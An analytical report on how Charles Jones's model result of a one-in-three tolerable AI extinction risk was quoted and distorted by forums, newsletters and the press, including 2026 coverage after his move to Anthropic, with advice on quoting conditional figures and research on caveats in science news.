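In its written summary of the May 2023 lecture, Markus' Academy gave the one-in-three figure and mentioned log utility and the planner, but replaced the growth rate and the hazard with "a high-level parametrization", so readers could not redo the calculation from the summary. Markus' Academy also wrote that the result is very sensitive to risk aversion, and that the planner may refuse AI altogether if people are already rich enough or the hazard is too high. The summary has no numbers for either case and no warning about how to use the result.

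A year later, the writer Dave Gilson included all four conditions in the Stanford business school article. He named log utility, the growth rate and the yearly hazard, reported that doubling the hazard makes it best never to run the AI, and ended with Jones's caution about the results. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, kept all four conditions when it reposted the article.

Even this careful article attributed the choice to people in general rather than to the people in Jones's model. Gilson wrote that "people would accept" a substantial chance of extinction, which sounds like a survey result, although Jones had not surveyed anyone. In the same article, Jones spoke more precisely of "people with log preferences in the simple model", but a hurried reader could miss the difference.

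Gilson also quoted Jones as saying that 10% growth would be just as good as a singularity. That is roughly true at γ = 2 but not near log utility, the assumption that produced the article's most striking number.

The Digital Speaker's *AI*, an undated blog post, condenses the article to a few sentences. It keeps the 10% growth and the 1% yearly risk but omits log utility, the lower results and the article's caution. It says Jones's models suggest "people might accept" a one-in-three chance of apocalypse for a 50-fold rise in income. The post does direct readers to the full article.

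Jones also condensed the result into two slides for a meeting of growth economists in July 2025, and he repeated them in his August slides. In October, he showed nearly the same pair in *A.I. & Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) to the board of the Public Affairs Council, an association for people who handle companies' dealings with government. In all three sets, he states the assumptions of log utility and 10% growth, but he applies the 33% to a "one-time small chance" that AI kills everyone instead of to a yearly hazard.

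The new wording probably comes from the comparison Jones uses to introduce the problem, which he calls the Oppenheimer question. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a single risk on a single day. Replacing the yearly hazard with a single risk barely affects the number, but the slides now leave out the result that doubling the yearly hazard reduces the tolerable risk to zero.

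The slides do include lower figures for more cautious planners, but these differ from the working paper's. The slides give a cutoff of "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, while the working paper's cutoffs for a one-time risk are 4.9% and 1.9%. In a September 2025 talk, which the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025) records in full, Jones gave 2% for γ = 2 and 0.5% for γ = 3. The slides cite the 2024 journal version, so the talk's lower figures should be checked there before they are repeated.

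Jones also gave his clearest assessment of the one-in-three figure in the San Francisco talk. He described his models as toy models, explained log utility, and told the audience he had learned from the result that he was not a log-utility person himself, because "there's no way I would take a one in three chance". He said the risk he would accept was nearer half a percent, but considering longer lives made him wonder whether he should accept 25%.

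Jones then spent the rest of his prepared remarks on reducing the danger. He guessed that the world spends about $1 billion on AI safety and said $100 billion a year would be easy to justify. He also suggested taxing the chips used to train AI at about ten times their price, to slow development and pay for safety research. Quoting only the 33% from this talk could make Jones seem to favor pressing ahead, when he had argued for slowing down.

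### Forum posts

On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, the post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* reproduces the four findings from the paper's introduction. These include the one-in-three figure with log utility, the much lower tolerance at γ of 2 or more, and the exception for longer lives. The post leaves out the growth rate and the hazard. The abstract it quotes differs slightly from the one in the working paper, so the poster was probably reading an earlier draft.

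After finishing the paper, the same person added a comparison with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter". Aaronson had defined this as the largest chance of existential catastrophe someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said his own might be as high as 2%. According to the post, Jones calculated the ideal Faust parameter and got some answers far above 2%.

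The comparison quickly shows what kind of number Jones produced and distinguishes it from p(doom). But Aaronson stated a personal preference about a gain in knowledge, while Jones calculated a planner's choice about wealth and longer lives. Either difference could explain a gap between 2% and 33%. The post also simplifies the role of risk aversion by treating any value above 1 as much more conservative. In Jones's second model, the cutoff at γ = 1.01 is still 35%.

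One reader's comment on the post gives one of the best explanations of a low figure in the sample. The reader pointed out that the smallest cutoff in the table, about 2%, holds only if AI does nothing to reduce human mortality, growth reaches 10% instead of 2%, and the value of extra wealth falls off very quickly. The same reader suspected that the model's other assumptions were unrealistic enough that all the figures should be treated skeptically. Another commenter saw no value in the numbers because so many of the inputs were unknown or matters of opinion.

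In March 2024, LessWrong user harsimony posted *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, which starts from Jones's second model and so skips the one-in-three result. It begins with a cutoff of 30% for infinite wealth and halved mortality. Its main addition is population growth, which raises the cutoff to 52%, or lowers it to 8% if the planner is very cautious about population size. The post justifies bounded utility by citing a measured risk aversion of about 1.5, but 30% is Jones's result at γ = 2. At γ = 1.5, his formula gives 37.5%.

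harsimony also compared the results with a list of published p(doom) estimates. By the post's count their median was 25%, below three of its four cutoffs, and harsimony asked whether most of these planners would therefore be fine with going ahead. This is the right way to use the two kinds of number together, but the answer depends on the benefits. All four cutoffs assume infinite wealth and a faster-growing population. If AI brought only the wealth, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 7.1%, and the planner would refuse.

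Elsewhere the post mixes up the two kinds of number. A footnote describes the lowest acceptable chance of survival as "essentially 1-p(doom)", which would make the planner's limit a forecast. Another sentence calls Jones's cutoffs the maximum acceptable probability of survival, when they are the maximum acceptable probability of extinction. These errors don't affect the calculations, but anyone who copied either sentence would misstate what the numbers mean.

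Houlden published his summary and extension on the Effective Altruism Forum on 22 April 2024. The forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about extinction. He explains the utility functions, the growth rate, the yearly hazard and the results for cautious planners. He warns at the start that by "optimal" he means optimal for a social planner with a particular discount rate. No other retelling in the sample is as explicit about who is choosing. Houlden's summary is also the most thorough. He knew the paper before it circulated, and Jones had already thanked him for comments in the working paper.

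Houlden then added ordinary growth of 2% a year outside the period of AI use. With γ just above 1 and Jones's other inputs, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15, so the total extinction risk falls from 31% to 14%. (A discount rate of about 5% reproduces his 15 years, and lower rates shorten the period further.) He described the effect as pretty modest, which is fair for his examples with 30% growth, but here it cuts the best-known figure by more than half.

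Another of his changes raises the tolerable risk instead. If AI also makes the population grow while it runs, each percentage point of that growth cancels a percentage point of yearly hazard in the planner's calculation. If the hazard is 1% and AI adds half a percentage point to population growth, Houlden's rule has a planner with log utility run the AI for 140 years instead of 40, with a total extinction risk of 75%. If the added population growth equaled the hazard, the planner would never have a reason to stop.

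### Newsletters and the press

Growiec and Prettner dated their first draft 11 March 2025. The next day, Pethokoukis (2025) discussed it in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, published in his newsletter *Faster, Please!*, which promotes faster technological progress. He told readers that if people are as risk-averse as research suggests, the acceptable risk of extinction is less than one in a hundred thousand. A copy of the newsletter email survives on another site.

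He did not give a value for risk aversion, a growth rate or a discount rate. His figure is close to the results for γ = 2 in the paper's 2026 version. Readers of the newsletter could not have known that log utility would raise the figure to 45% in the paper's main example.

Pethokoukis added that even people much less worried about risk would give up over 90% of consumption to prevent extinction by AI. He did not say how large a risk they would be removing, although the amount they would give up depends heavily on the size of that risk.

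Pethokoukis went further than the model when he took the paper as a sign that some people who worry about AI want to end its development permanently. Growiec and Prettner had calculated when a planner would refuse transformative AI, but they had also found assumptions under which the planner would accept a large risk. Pethokoukis made the fair objection that their conclusions depend on assumptions nobody can prove and that small changes would produce different recommendations, but he didn't show readers any of the different results.

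Jones's spending paper got more attention from newsletters than his tolerable-risk figures did. Pethokoukis reported that the ideal spending on AI safety might be around 16% of output, with an average of 8% across many scenarios. The investment strategist Joachim Klement gave 15.3% for the main case, while Jones's March 2025 version has 15.8%. Klement also gave the 5.9% and 29.5% at the ends of Jones's range. He called the exercise a thought experiment and stated its assumption of a 1% risk over ten years.

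Klement wrote that safety work would cut the risk in half, an important change from Jones's model, in which half is the most that any amount of spending could remove. He then treated society's failure to spend such sums on safety as proof that it is careless about the future. That conclusion is too strong even on Jones's assumptions, because optimal spending in the main case falls to zero once the calculation includes all ten years of cost.

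In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans reported from a conference where Jones presented the spending paper. He repeated that society should be willing to pay $100 billion, and probably 5% of GDP, to deal with the danger. He did not mention that the $100 billion was a yearly sum in the San Francisco talk, or that Jones marked the reasoning behind the 5% as incomplete in his slides because it ignores how well safety spending works. He did report that another economist, Chevalier, gave a much lower value of a life, which would reduce the justified spending. Jones thanked both Gans and Houlden in the working paper, but Gans left out the one-in-three figure.

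Four web searches naming the economist Tyler Cowen, *The Economist*, the *Financial Times*, Vox and Bloomberg found no use of the figures by any of them. This is weak evidence, because a few searches can easily miss a newspaper column or a podcast. Among policy bodies, the San Francisco Fed hosted Jones as a speaker, but it stated that the views were the speakers' own, and it did not use his figure in any analysis.

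### Which figures and conditions spread

The table covers texts that repeat tolerable-risk figures. It omits the posts by Klement and Gans because they cover spending figures, which depend on different assumptions.

| Retelling | Utility function | Growth and hazard | Contrary results | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markus' Academy | Log | Neither | In words, without numbers | None |
| LessWrong post on the paper | Log | Growth only, in a comment | Yes | In a comment |
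| *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* | γ above 1 | Growth, with a one-time risk | Yes, from 8% to 52% | The author's own |
| Houlden | Several values of γ | Both | Yes | The author's own |
| Stanford business school and SIEPR | Log | Both | Yes | Jones's |
| The Digital Speaker | Not named | Both | None | None |
| Jones's slides | Log | Growth, with a one-time risk | Yes, but not the zero | Only the title "A Thought Experiment" |
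| San Francisco Fed | Log | Growth, with a one-time risk | Yes, but not the zero | "Toy model" |
| Pethokoukis | Risk aversion, without a value | Neither | None for tolerable risk | The author's own criticism |

Among the texts that repeat the one-in-three figure, only The Digital Speaker's omits the condition of log utility. Writers may have kept this condition more often than the growth rate or the hazard because the working paper's introduction includes it in the same sentence as the figure. That sentence leaves out the other two conditions, so anyone who copies it, as the LessWrong post did, omits them too. Jones's warning that he is not offering an exact answer is in the paragraph just before the list of findings, so a writer who copies only the list leaves it out. None of the written retellings includes his remark that the hazard values were "completely made up".

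Writers left out assumptions when quoting low figures as well as high ones. Pethokoukis gave fewer of the assumptions behind one in a hundred thousand than The Digital Speaker gave for one in three, while the LessWrong commenter explained everything a reader needed to interpret the 2%. How much they explained may have depended more on the audience than on the size of the number. Pethokoukis and The Digital Speaker were condensing a long text for general readers, whereas the commenter was explaining a table to people discussing the paper. With so few examples, this is only a guess.

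The one-in-three figure appears in at least nine of the fourteen texts, more than any other result. Seven of the nine came from Jones himself or from an institution that employed or hosted him. The other two are the LessWrong post and The Digital Speaker. This sample therefore offers little evidence that the figure had spread far beyond Jones and those institutions before 2026. The zero at a 2% hazard appears only in Gilson's article, its repost and Houlden's summary. All three newsletters used Jones's spending figures, but none mentioned that the best amount to spend was zero in a third of his simulations. Nobody in the sample quoted Growiec and Prettner's 45%.

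## Tracing the quotations after Jones's move to Anthropic in 2026

In June 2026, news of Jones's next employer gave campaigners and journalists a reason to look up the paper behind the one-in-three figure.

### The appointment

Jones is on leave from Stanford to work at the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the company, according to SIEPR's undated announcement *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. The announcement describes the move as recent. He was still about to join on 25 June, according to a post listed that day, so he probably started in the summer.

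The announcement is mainly about a second appointment. Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May, chose Jones to co-lead a task force on how AI and other general-purpose technologies affect productivity and jobs. The other leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Asha Sharma, who oversees Microsoft's Xbox unit. SIEPR mentions that Jones has studied both faster growth and catastrophe as possible results of AI, but gives no figures.

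The one-in-three result is older than either job, and in the 2023 working paper Jones stated that he had nothing to disclose.

### Miotti's post

Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI. The June post describes Jones as an "economist who'll be joining Anthropic" and quotes a sentence from his paper, which says that with log utility it is optimal to take a one-in-three chance of ending human existence for a two-thirds chance of raising living standards 55-fold.

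Miotti copied the sentence exactly, including the opening "In other words", which refers to the sentence before it. The post leaves out the assumption Jones states in that earlier sentence, that the risk is 1% a year for 40 years. It also leaves out the result in Jones's next paragraph, where he doubles the yearly risk to 2% and the planner never switches the AI on.

Someone who knows the model can recover part of what is missing, though few people who saw the post on X could have done so. A total risk of one in three means the yearly hazard multiplied by the number of years is about 0.4. A 55-fold rise in consumption means the growth rate multiplied by the number of years is about 4, so growth must be ten times the hazard. Under log utility, the planner stops when the value of a year of life reaches that ratio, 10. That value has risen by 4 along the way, so it started at 6. If the hazard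 were doubled, the ratio would fall to 5, below the starting value, and the planner would refuse to start.

The quoted figure is also the highest of the six in the paper's table of results for this model. The others are 4%, 2% and three zeros. So in half of the combinations of risk aversion and hazard that Jones tried, his planner never uses the AI, a result much closer to ControlAI's own position.

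It is unclear how many people saw the post. Backlist, a site that uses a language model to rank posts from its owner's timeline, placed it 57th on 25 June, but the ranking is based on substance, not popularity.

### Retellings abroad

Two retellings in Russian credit different English-language articles. The video-game site PlayGround.ru traces the attention to a *Financial Times* article about Jones's research on superintelligent AI. In Focus, Kovalenko credits the American technology site Futurism. Neither credit shows whether the article appeared before Miotti's post or drew on it.

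The PlayGround.ru headline translates roughly as "Anthropic economist called the risk of humanity's disappearance 'optimal' for the sake of superintelligent AI". Jones does use the word "optimal". In economics it means only that a choice scores highest by the model's own measure of welfare, but in a headline it sounds like approval. The headline also makes the economist seem willing to risk everyone's life for the technology itself, whereas the planner in Jones's model takes the risk to make everyone far richer through AI.

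Kovalenko's article, published on 1 July, quotes more of the paper than Miotti did, including the sentences about a 1% risk each year for 40 years and about log utility. Somebody between the paper and Focus must therefore have gone back to the original. A reader could work out the missing growth rate, because a 55-fold rise over 40 years requires growth of about 10% a year. Few retellings from before 2026 contain this much of the calculation.

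But Kovalenko then explains the quotations incorrectly. He or she writes that "Johnson", a slip for Jones, considers a 33% chance of humanity's death acceptable because AI could lead to an economic boom. Jones had calculated what a planner would do under certain assumptions, but the article presents this as his own view. The word "boom" also understates the benefit, because people usually think of a boom as a few good years, not a 55-fold rise in living standards. This makes the gamble sound more foolish than the one in the paper.

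"Acceptable" is also the wrong word for 33%, which is the risk the planner would choose. The largest risk the planner would accept is 61%, and reporting that figure accurately would have been more alarming than the headline.

The headline of Kovalenko's article combines the "acceptable" 33% with the news that the largest company in the AI market has hired an expert. Kovalenko argues that Jones's view will fit perfectly at Anthropic because the company uses public worry about AI to claim moral superiority over its competitors. Kovalenko then discusses the American military's use of Anthropic's AI, Claude, in planning strikes on Iran.

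This argument comes close to treating the 33% as a p(doom). A high estimate of the danger would fit a company that talks about its worries, but a high tolerance for danger suggests a lack of worry.

The table compares the wording at each step.

| Version | Who accepts the risk | Conditions included | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's paper | A planner | Log utility, 1% yearly hazard, 10% growth, value of life of 6 | 55-fold rise in living standards |
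| Miotti's post | Nobody named | Log utility | 55-fold rise in living standards |
| PlayGround.ru headline | An Anthropic economist | None | Superintelligent AI |
| Quotations in Focus | Nobody named | Log utility, 1% yearly hazard for 40 years | 55-fold rise in living standards |
| Kovalenko's explanation | Jones | None | An economic boom |
| Focus headline | Nobody named | None | None |

Kovalenko also quotes an objection from social media that extinction isn't like poker, where players can trust the mathematics because a good bet pays off over many hands even if they lose this one. Humanity does gamble only once here, but so does a patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and it is still sensible for the patient to weigh the odds.

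The comparison with gambling does show that log utility works oddly in Jones's model, where it doesn't protect the planner from ruin. Some gamblers use log utility for that purpose. A bettor who maximises the expected logarithm of their money never stakes all of it on a bet they might lose, because the logarithm approaches minus infinity as the money runs out. In Jones's model, extinction gives a well-being of zero, only 6 below today's level, so a large enough gain can outweigh that loss.

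### Whether the quotation was fair

Miotti's post has a good defence. The sentence is in the paper, and Miotti kept the assumption that affects the result most. Jones had highlighted the same result in his introduction and on his slides. He also wrote parts of the paper as advice, so a reader who takes them as recommendations is not being careless. For example, he concluded that with log utility and a 1% hazard, "we should run the A.I." until consumption has risen 55-fold.

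The public also has a stake in how people at AI companies think about extinction, since those companies may expose everyone to the risk without asking for consent. Jones has even more reason to expect people to read his work closely because he advises the Federal Reserve on AI while on leave at Anthropic.

Some critics reject any calculation that trades human survival for consumption. They would object to a tolerable risk of 4% as much as to one of 33%, so they may see no need to explain how the hazard changes the result. This is probably the best reason for leaving out the other conditions, though their objection doesn't require choosing the largest number in the table.

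The main problem with the post is that Miotti's introduction names Jones's future employer, which invites readers to treat the sentence as evidence of what Jones will tell Anthropic. ControlAI could have quoted better evidence from Jones's San Francisco talk, public since September 2025, in which he rejected the one-in-three gamble for himself and argued for slowing AI down.

Research by Anthropic's economists does not establish the company's position either. The economist Anton Korinek, who is also affiliated with the Anthropic Institute, gave a keynote at the Bank of England in June 2026. In his slides, *Transformative AI*, Korinek (2026) stated that the views were his own, came from research at the University of Virginia and did not necessarily represent Anthropic or its institute. That disclaimer covers only his talk, and a company's choice of hires does reveal something about its interests.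 Still, Anthropic could want Jones for his work on growth, automation or safety spending without endorsing one result from a model he built in 2023.

Web searches found no public reply from Jones, Anthropic or other economists to the June quotations. They may have replied on social media or in interviews, which searches often miss.

### The September estimates

On 8 September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and posted a warning on X. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied that this was correct, and put the odds of extinction within the next ten years at over 10%.

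The two statements are easy to confuse. Coxon gave no probability and was writing about a period of roughly four years, while Hubinger gave a probability for a ten-year period. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* combines Hubinger's number with his remark that AI could kill everyone, and omits the ten-year period. Read literally, "could" also makes the claim weaker than Hubinger's, which was a 10% chance that everyone *will* die.

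Other researchers supported the warning, though not always with the same prediction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His phrase gives no number, and people could permanently lose control of AI without going extinct. Headlines can therefore omit the details of forecasts, as they do with tolerable-risk figures.

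Coxon had insisted that the warning was not a marketing stunt. But Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or an attempt to sell through fear, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

The computer scientist Cal Newport went further, with a blog post headline accusing Anthropic of having just threatened to kill billions of people. Newport's account of the danger is narrower than Hubinger's, covering AI agents that companies equip with powerful tools and leave running unsupervised for days, with few limits on what they can do. But his headline presents an employee's estimate of a danger as a threat by the employer. Kovalenko had made a similar leap in July, using a result in Jones's model to judge the character of the company that hired him.

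Fortune (2026) explained the strong reaction to Coxon's post partly by the public mood. An earlier resignation, in February, came just as American opinion was turning against data centres. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and in other polls at least 71% opposed having one in their own area. These polls suggest that the AI industry had become unpopular, but they are weak evidence about extinction. The same coverage reported that 77% of people said they were worried about higher electricity bills.

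### Whether the one-in-three figure returned

Web searches found no text from September or October 2026 that used Jones's figure, either correctly or by mistaking it for a forecast, even though Anthropic had recently hired him and extinction was in the news in September.

The closest link is a joke about a different economic model. The day after the posts by Coxon and Hubinger, Anthropic published *What will our economic future look like?*, which explains how AI might change work. It treats each job as a bundle of tasks. A nurse, for example, draws blood, updates charts and orders supplies. AI could take over some tasks, help with others or create new ones.

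Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* mocked the company for leaving out the outcome in which everybody dies, and joked that 30% unemployment didn't sound so bad by comparison. Leaving out that outcome is reasonable in an employment forecast, which can assume that people survive, but it would be a serious flaw in a calculation of whether to build the technology at all, such as Jones's.

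Investors may soon ask similar questions. Fortune (2026) noted that AI companies preparing to go public will have to disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones. Such a disclosure would describe how dangerous the technology is, but it could leave out how much of that danger the company was prepared to accept.

### Two numbers from one company

No clear mix-up turned up, though one would be easy to make. Suppose another Anthropic researcher told a reporter that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. That number would match Jones's and come from the same company. If scientists then discovered that AI could double human lifespans, Jones's figure for tolerable risk would rise because there would be more to gain, but the researcher's estimate would change only if the discovery also changed the danger.

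People can make the opposite mistake with Hubinger's 10% by reading it as a risk that Anthropic has decided to accept. His job there is not evidence of that, because he leads a safety team and may believe that other people would create the danger anyway and that his work reduces it.

Jones's 33% depends on an assumed danger of 1% a year. Using Hubinger's 10% estimate means replacing that assumption and recalculating the tolerable risk. It would therefore also be wrong to conclude that Anthropic should go ahead because its researcher's 10% is below its economist's 33%.

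If the danger is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years is equivalent to a yearly hazard of about 1.05%. This is almost exactly the value that Jones made up. The table shows what happens in his first model for several ten-year risks, with log utility, 10% growth and a value of life of 6. (These are calculations from the model, not results by Jones or Hubinger.)

| Estimated risk over ten years | Yearly hazard | Years of AI use | Total tolerable risk |
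|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05% | 35 | 31% |
| 12% | 1.28% | 18 | 21% |
| 15% | 1.63% | 1.5 | 2.5% |
| 16% | 1.74% | 0 | 0% |

Raising the estimate from 10% to 16% lowers the tolerable risk from almost a third to zero. At γ = 2, the tolerable risk is only about 4% even in the first row. The conversion is rough, because Hubinger did not say that the danger would be constant or would begin at the same time as rapid growth. He also said only "over 10%", so every row with a higher estimate is compatible with his view, including the one in which the planner never switches the AI on.

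## Quoting a figure without losing its conditions

Most of the mistakes in the quotations so far were easy to avoid. A journalist, campaigner or official can check a tolerable-risk figure against the original paper in a few minutes before repeating it.

### Six checks

1. Find the table the number comes from. An introduction or a slide often gives a single result, while the table also shows what happens under other assumptions.
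2. Name the benefit, the utility function, the value of life and the kind of risk. Growth alone is a different benefit from growth with longer lives, and a risk of 1% a year for 40 years is a total risk of 33%.
3. Report the nearest result that points the other way. Change one input at a time and look for a result that would reverse the decision. If there are several, choose the one that changes the least certain input.
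4. Say which inputs the author estimated and which the author assumed. Jones based his value of life on what people pay for safety, but he assumed the 10% growth and made up the 1% yearly hazard. Risk aversion is somewhere in between, because economists have measured it in individuals but not in a society facing extinction.
5. Attribute the number to the model, not to its author's wishes. Jones has said that he would refuse the one-in-three gamble himself.
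6. Check the units. Growiec and Prettner list risks as probabilities, so 0.0028 means 0.28%, or about 1 in 360. Their result of 0.0000115 means 0.00115%, or 1 in 87,000. Anyone who simply adds a percent sign to it turns it into 1 in 8.7 million.

A writer can leave out a condition that barely affects the number. The discount rate has no effect on the one-in-three figure, so a news story doesn't need to mention it. It does need to mention the value of life, because raising that value from six years of consumption to ten lowers the figure to zero.

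### Three sentences corrected

The sentences below are invented, but each is of a common type.

*"An economist says a one-in-three risk of extinction is acceptable."* This turns a model's result into the economist's opinion and leaves out what society would get in return. "Acceptable" is also wrong, because one in three is the risk that comes with the best choice, not the largest risk the planner would take. The number is Jones's result for log utility and a 1% yearly hazard. The nearest contrary result is in the same row of his table, where a 2% hazard gives zero. A correct version would be:

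> The economist Charles Jones modeled a case in which AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year. He assumed that a year of life is worth six years of consumption and that every doubling of consumption adds the same well-being. Under these assumptions, the best choice for society carries a one-in-three total risk of extinction. Jones chose the 1% only as an illustration, and at 2% the best choice is never to use AI.

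*"Economics shows that only a one-in-100,000 risk is tolerable."* This figure comes from a single model, Growiec and Prettner's, and is rounded from 1 in 87,000. That result assumes risk aversion (γ) of 2, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. Other economists' models give different figures. Jones's second model, for example, gives 4.9% at the same γ. A quotation can leave out the discount rate, because all the rates Growiec and Prettner tried give tiny limits, between 1 in 490,000 and 1 in 79,000. It should still state the assumptions about risk aversion and the value of life, because they are why the number is so small.

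> In a model by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, a very risk-averse society would accept at most a 1-in-87,000 chance of immediate extinction in exchange for 30% yearly growth, largely because their formula implies that a year of life is worth 47,000 years of consumption. At the lower risk aversion they consider reasonable, the limit is about 1 in 360, and under log utility it is 45%.

The claim that "AI is worth almost any risk if it extends life" leaves out how much longer people would live, and the tolerable risk depends heavily on that. The claim probably rests on Jones's 91% cutoff, which assumes infinite consumption, a doubled life expectancy and very little discounting. The value of life hardly matters in this case, because any value of at least one year of consumption gives a cutoff of 91% or 92%.

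> In one of Jones's models, a risk-averse society would accept up to a 91% one-time risk of extinction if AI brought infinite wealth and doubled life expectancy to 200 years, and if society gave the distant future almost as much weight as the present. With Jones's usual discounting, the limit falls to 30%, or to 7% if AI brought only the wealth.

A writer who meant Bostrom's 97.1% would need a different correction, starting with the fact that that figure counts only people alive today.

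### How exaggeration reaches the news

The best evidence on how conditions get lost comes from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the journal articles they described and with any news coverage, 668 stories in all. The study counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article.

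| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the press release did | News that exaggerated when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Firmer claims of cause, based on correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or laboratory results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was already in the press releases. The study can't prove that they caused the exaggerated news, since the scientists may have told reporters the same things in interviews. But when the press release was careful, most of the news was too.

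Exaggeration also didn't clearly increase news coverage. Exaggerated press releases were covered about seven percentage points more often in each of the three comparisons. That difference could be chance, but the data don't rule out a real advantage of 20 points or more.

More recent work finds a similar pattern on other subjects. *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases* (Eagle and Sherry, 2026) examined 61 press releases about a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head. It gave words such as "cause" two points, words such as "suggest" one and words such as "associated" none, then compared each press release's average score with that of the paper's abstract. The press release scored higher in 39 cases. The measure is crude, because "does not cause" scores as highly as "causes", and the largest gap in the sample depends on a single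 word in the press release. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* compared papers, press releases and news about the search for alien life, and found speculation and promises least often in the papers, by a wide margin.

The closest thing to a press release for a tolerable-risk figure is the paper's introduction, the author's slides or an article from the author's university. Anyone writing one of these should assume that readers will copy little beyond the sentence containing the number.

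### Whether caveats survive

In *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with nine British press offices, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested whether better press releases lead to better news. The researchers randomly assigned suggested edits to 312 press releases before the offices sent them out. Each release got wording that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit caveat about cause and effect, both, or only a trivial change of synonym. The offices could reject any suggestion. The researchers then checked 2,257 news items.

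The randomized comparison found small effects. Headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested better wording and 52% when they had not. Caveats appeared in 15% of news items with a suggested caveat and 10% without, a difference that could be chance. The effects were small partly because the press offices rejected many of the suggestions. They had also begun to write more carefully on their own, so the groups were too similar for a sensitive test.

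The differences are much larger when news items are compared by what their press releases actually contained. Caveats appeared in 20% of news items when the press release had one, and in fewer than 1% when it didn't. This comparison isn't randomized, so other differences between the press releases could explain part of the gap, but journalists seem unlikely to report a caveat that nobody had given them.

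The trial found no sign that caveats reduced news coverage. News outlets covered 53% of the press releases for which the researchers had suggested a caveat and 56% of the others, a difference well within chance. Press releases that actually contained caveats got more coverage than those that didn't, 66% against 52%.

Four in five news items dropped the caveat even when the press release included one. Writers can probably protect a condition better by putting it in the same sentence as the number, because then nobody can drop it without rewriting the claim. The trial supports this only weakly. Careful wording in a press release's main claim raised the share of careful claims in the news by 28 percentage points, compared with about 20 for separate caveats.

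Press officers can change their habits. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that causal overstatements became less common after the 2014 study.

### Whether uncertainty costs trust

Writers may also leave out conditions because they fear that readers will stop believing the number. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with four online experiments on 4,249 people. In the first, people read an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming since 1880. Some saw only the number, some also saw a range, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

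On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague warning. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number slightly and had almost no effect on trust in its source. Adding only the word "estimated" or "around" did not make people see the number as less certain.

The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a live story on unemployment. Some of them saw the rate as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They considered the figure less certain than did readers who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist just as much.

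Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same for Covid-19 statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Among 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range lowered trust in a hospitalisation rate slightly, and a vague warning lowered it more. A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, included a computer-modelled forecast of 591 deaths a day. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not reduce trust in the forecast. It also didn't make the forecast seem less certain, so some readers may have ignored the range.

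Reviews of the wider research mostly agree that communicating uncertainty has small effects on trust. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. That result may partly reflect weak tests. According to Fiedorek (2026), in *How to reliably report imprecise data*, the supposedly certain texts in 18 of the 28 experiments already contained words such as "about" or "maybe". *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge made communicators slightly more credible, while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect.

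The average reaction to a range can hide the people who react badly to it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier work, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

These results are a reason to avoid the most common short caveat, that a figure "depends on the assumptions". It resembles the vague warnings that lowered trust most, and it leaves out which assumption matters and which way the answer would move. "One in three, or zero if the yearly danger is 2%" is almost as short and includes both.

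### How far the health findings carry over

The findings about press releases probably apply fairly well to economic models. Journalists who rarely add a missing caveat about correlation are unlikely to add one about log utility, which fewer of them have heard of. Campaigners differ because they choose figures to support a cause and can post them without an editor, so evidence that exaggeration doesn't win more newspaper coverage may not persuade them.

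The findings about ranges are harder to apply to tolerable-risk figures. A range around an unemployment estimate shows how far it might be from the true rate, but a tolerable-risk figure has no true value in this sense. The 33% and the 0% in Jones's table are exact answers to different questions. A reader who sees "between 0% and 33%" might take 16% as the best guess, although nothing in the model supports that number, so the writer has to say what produces each end of the range.

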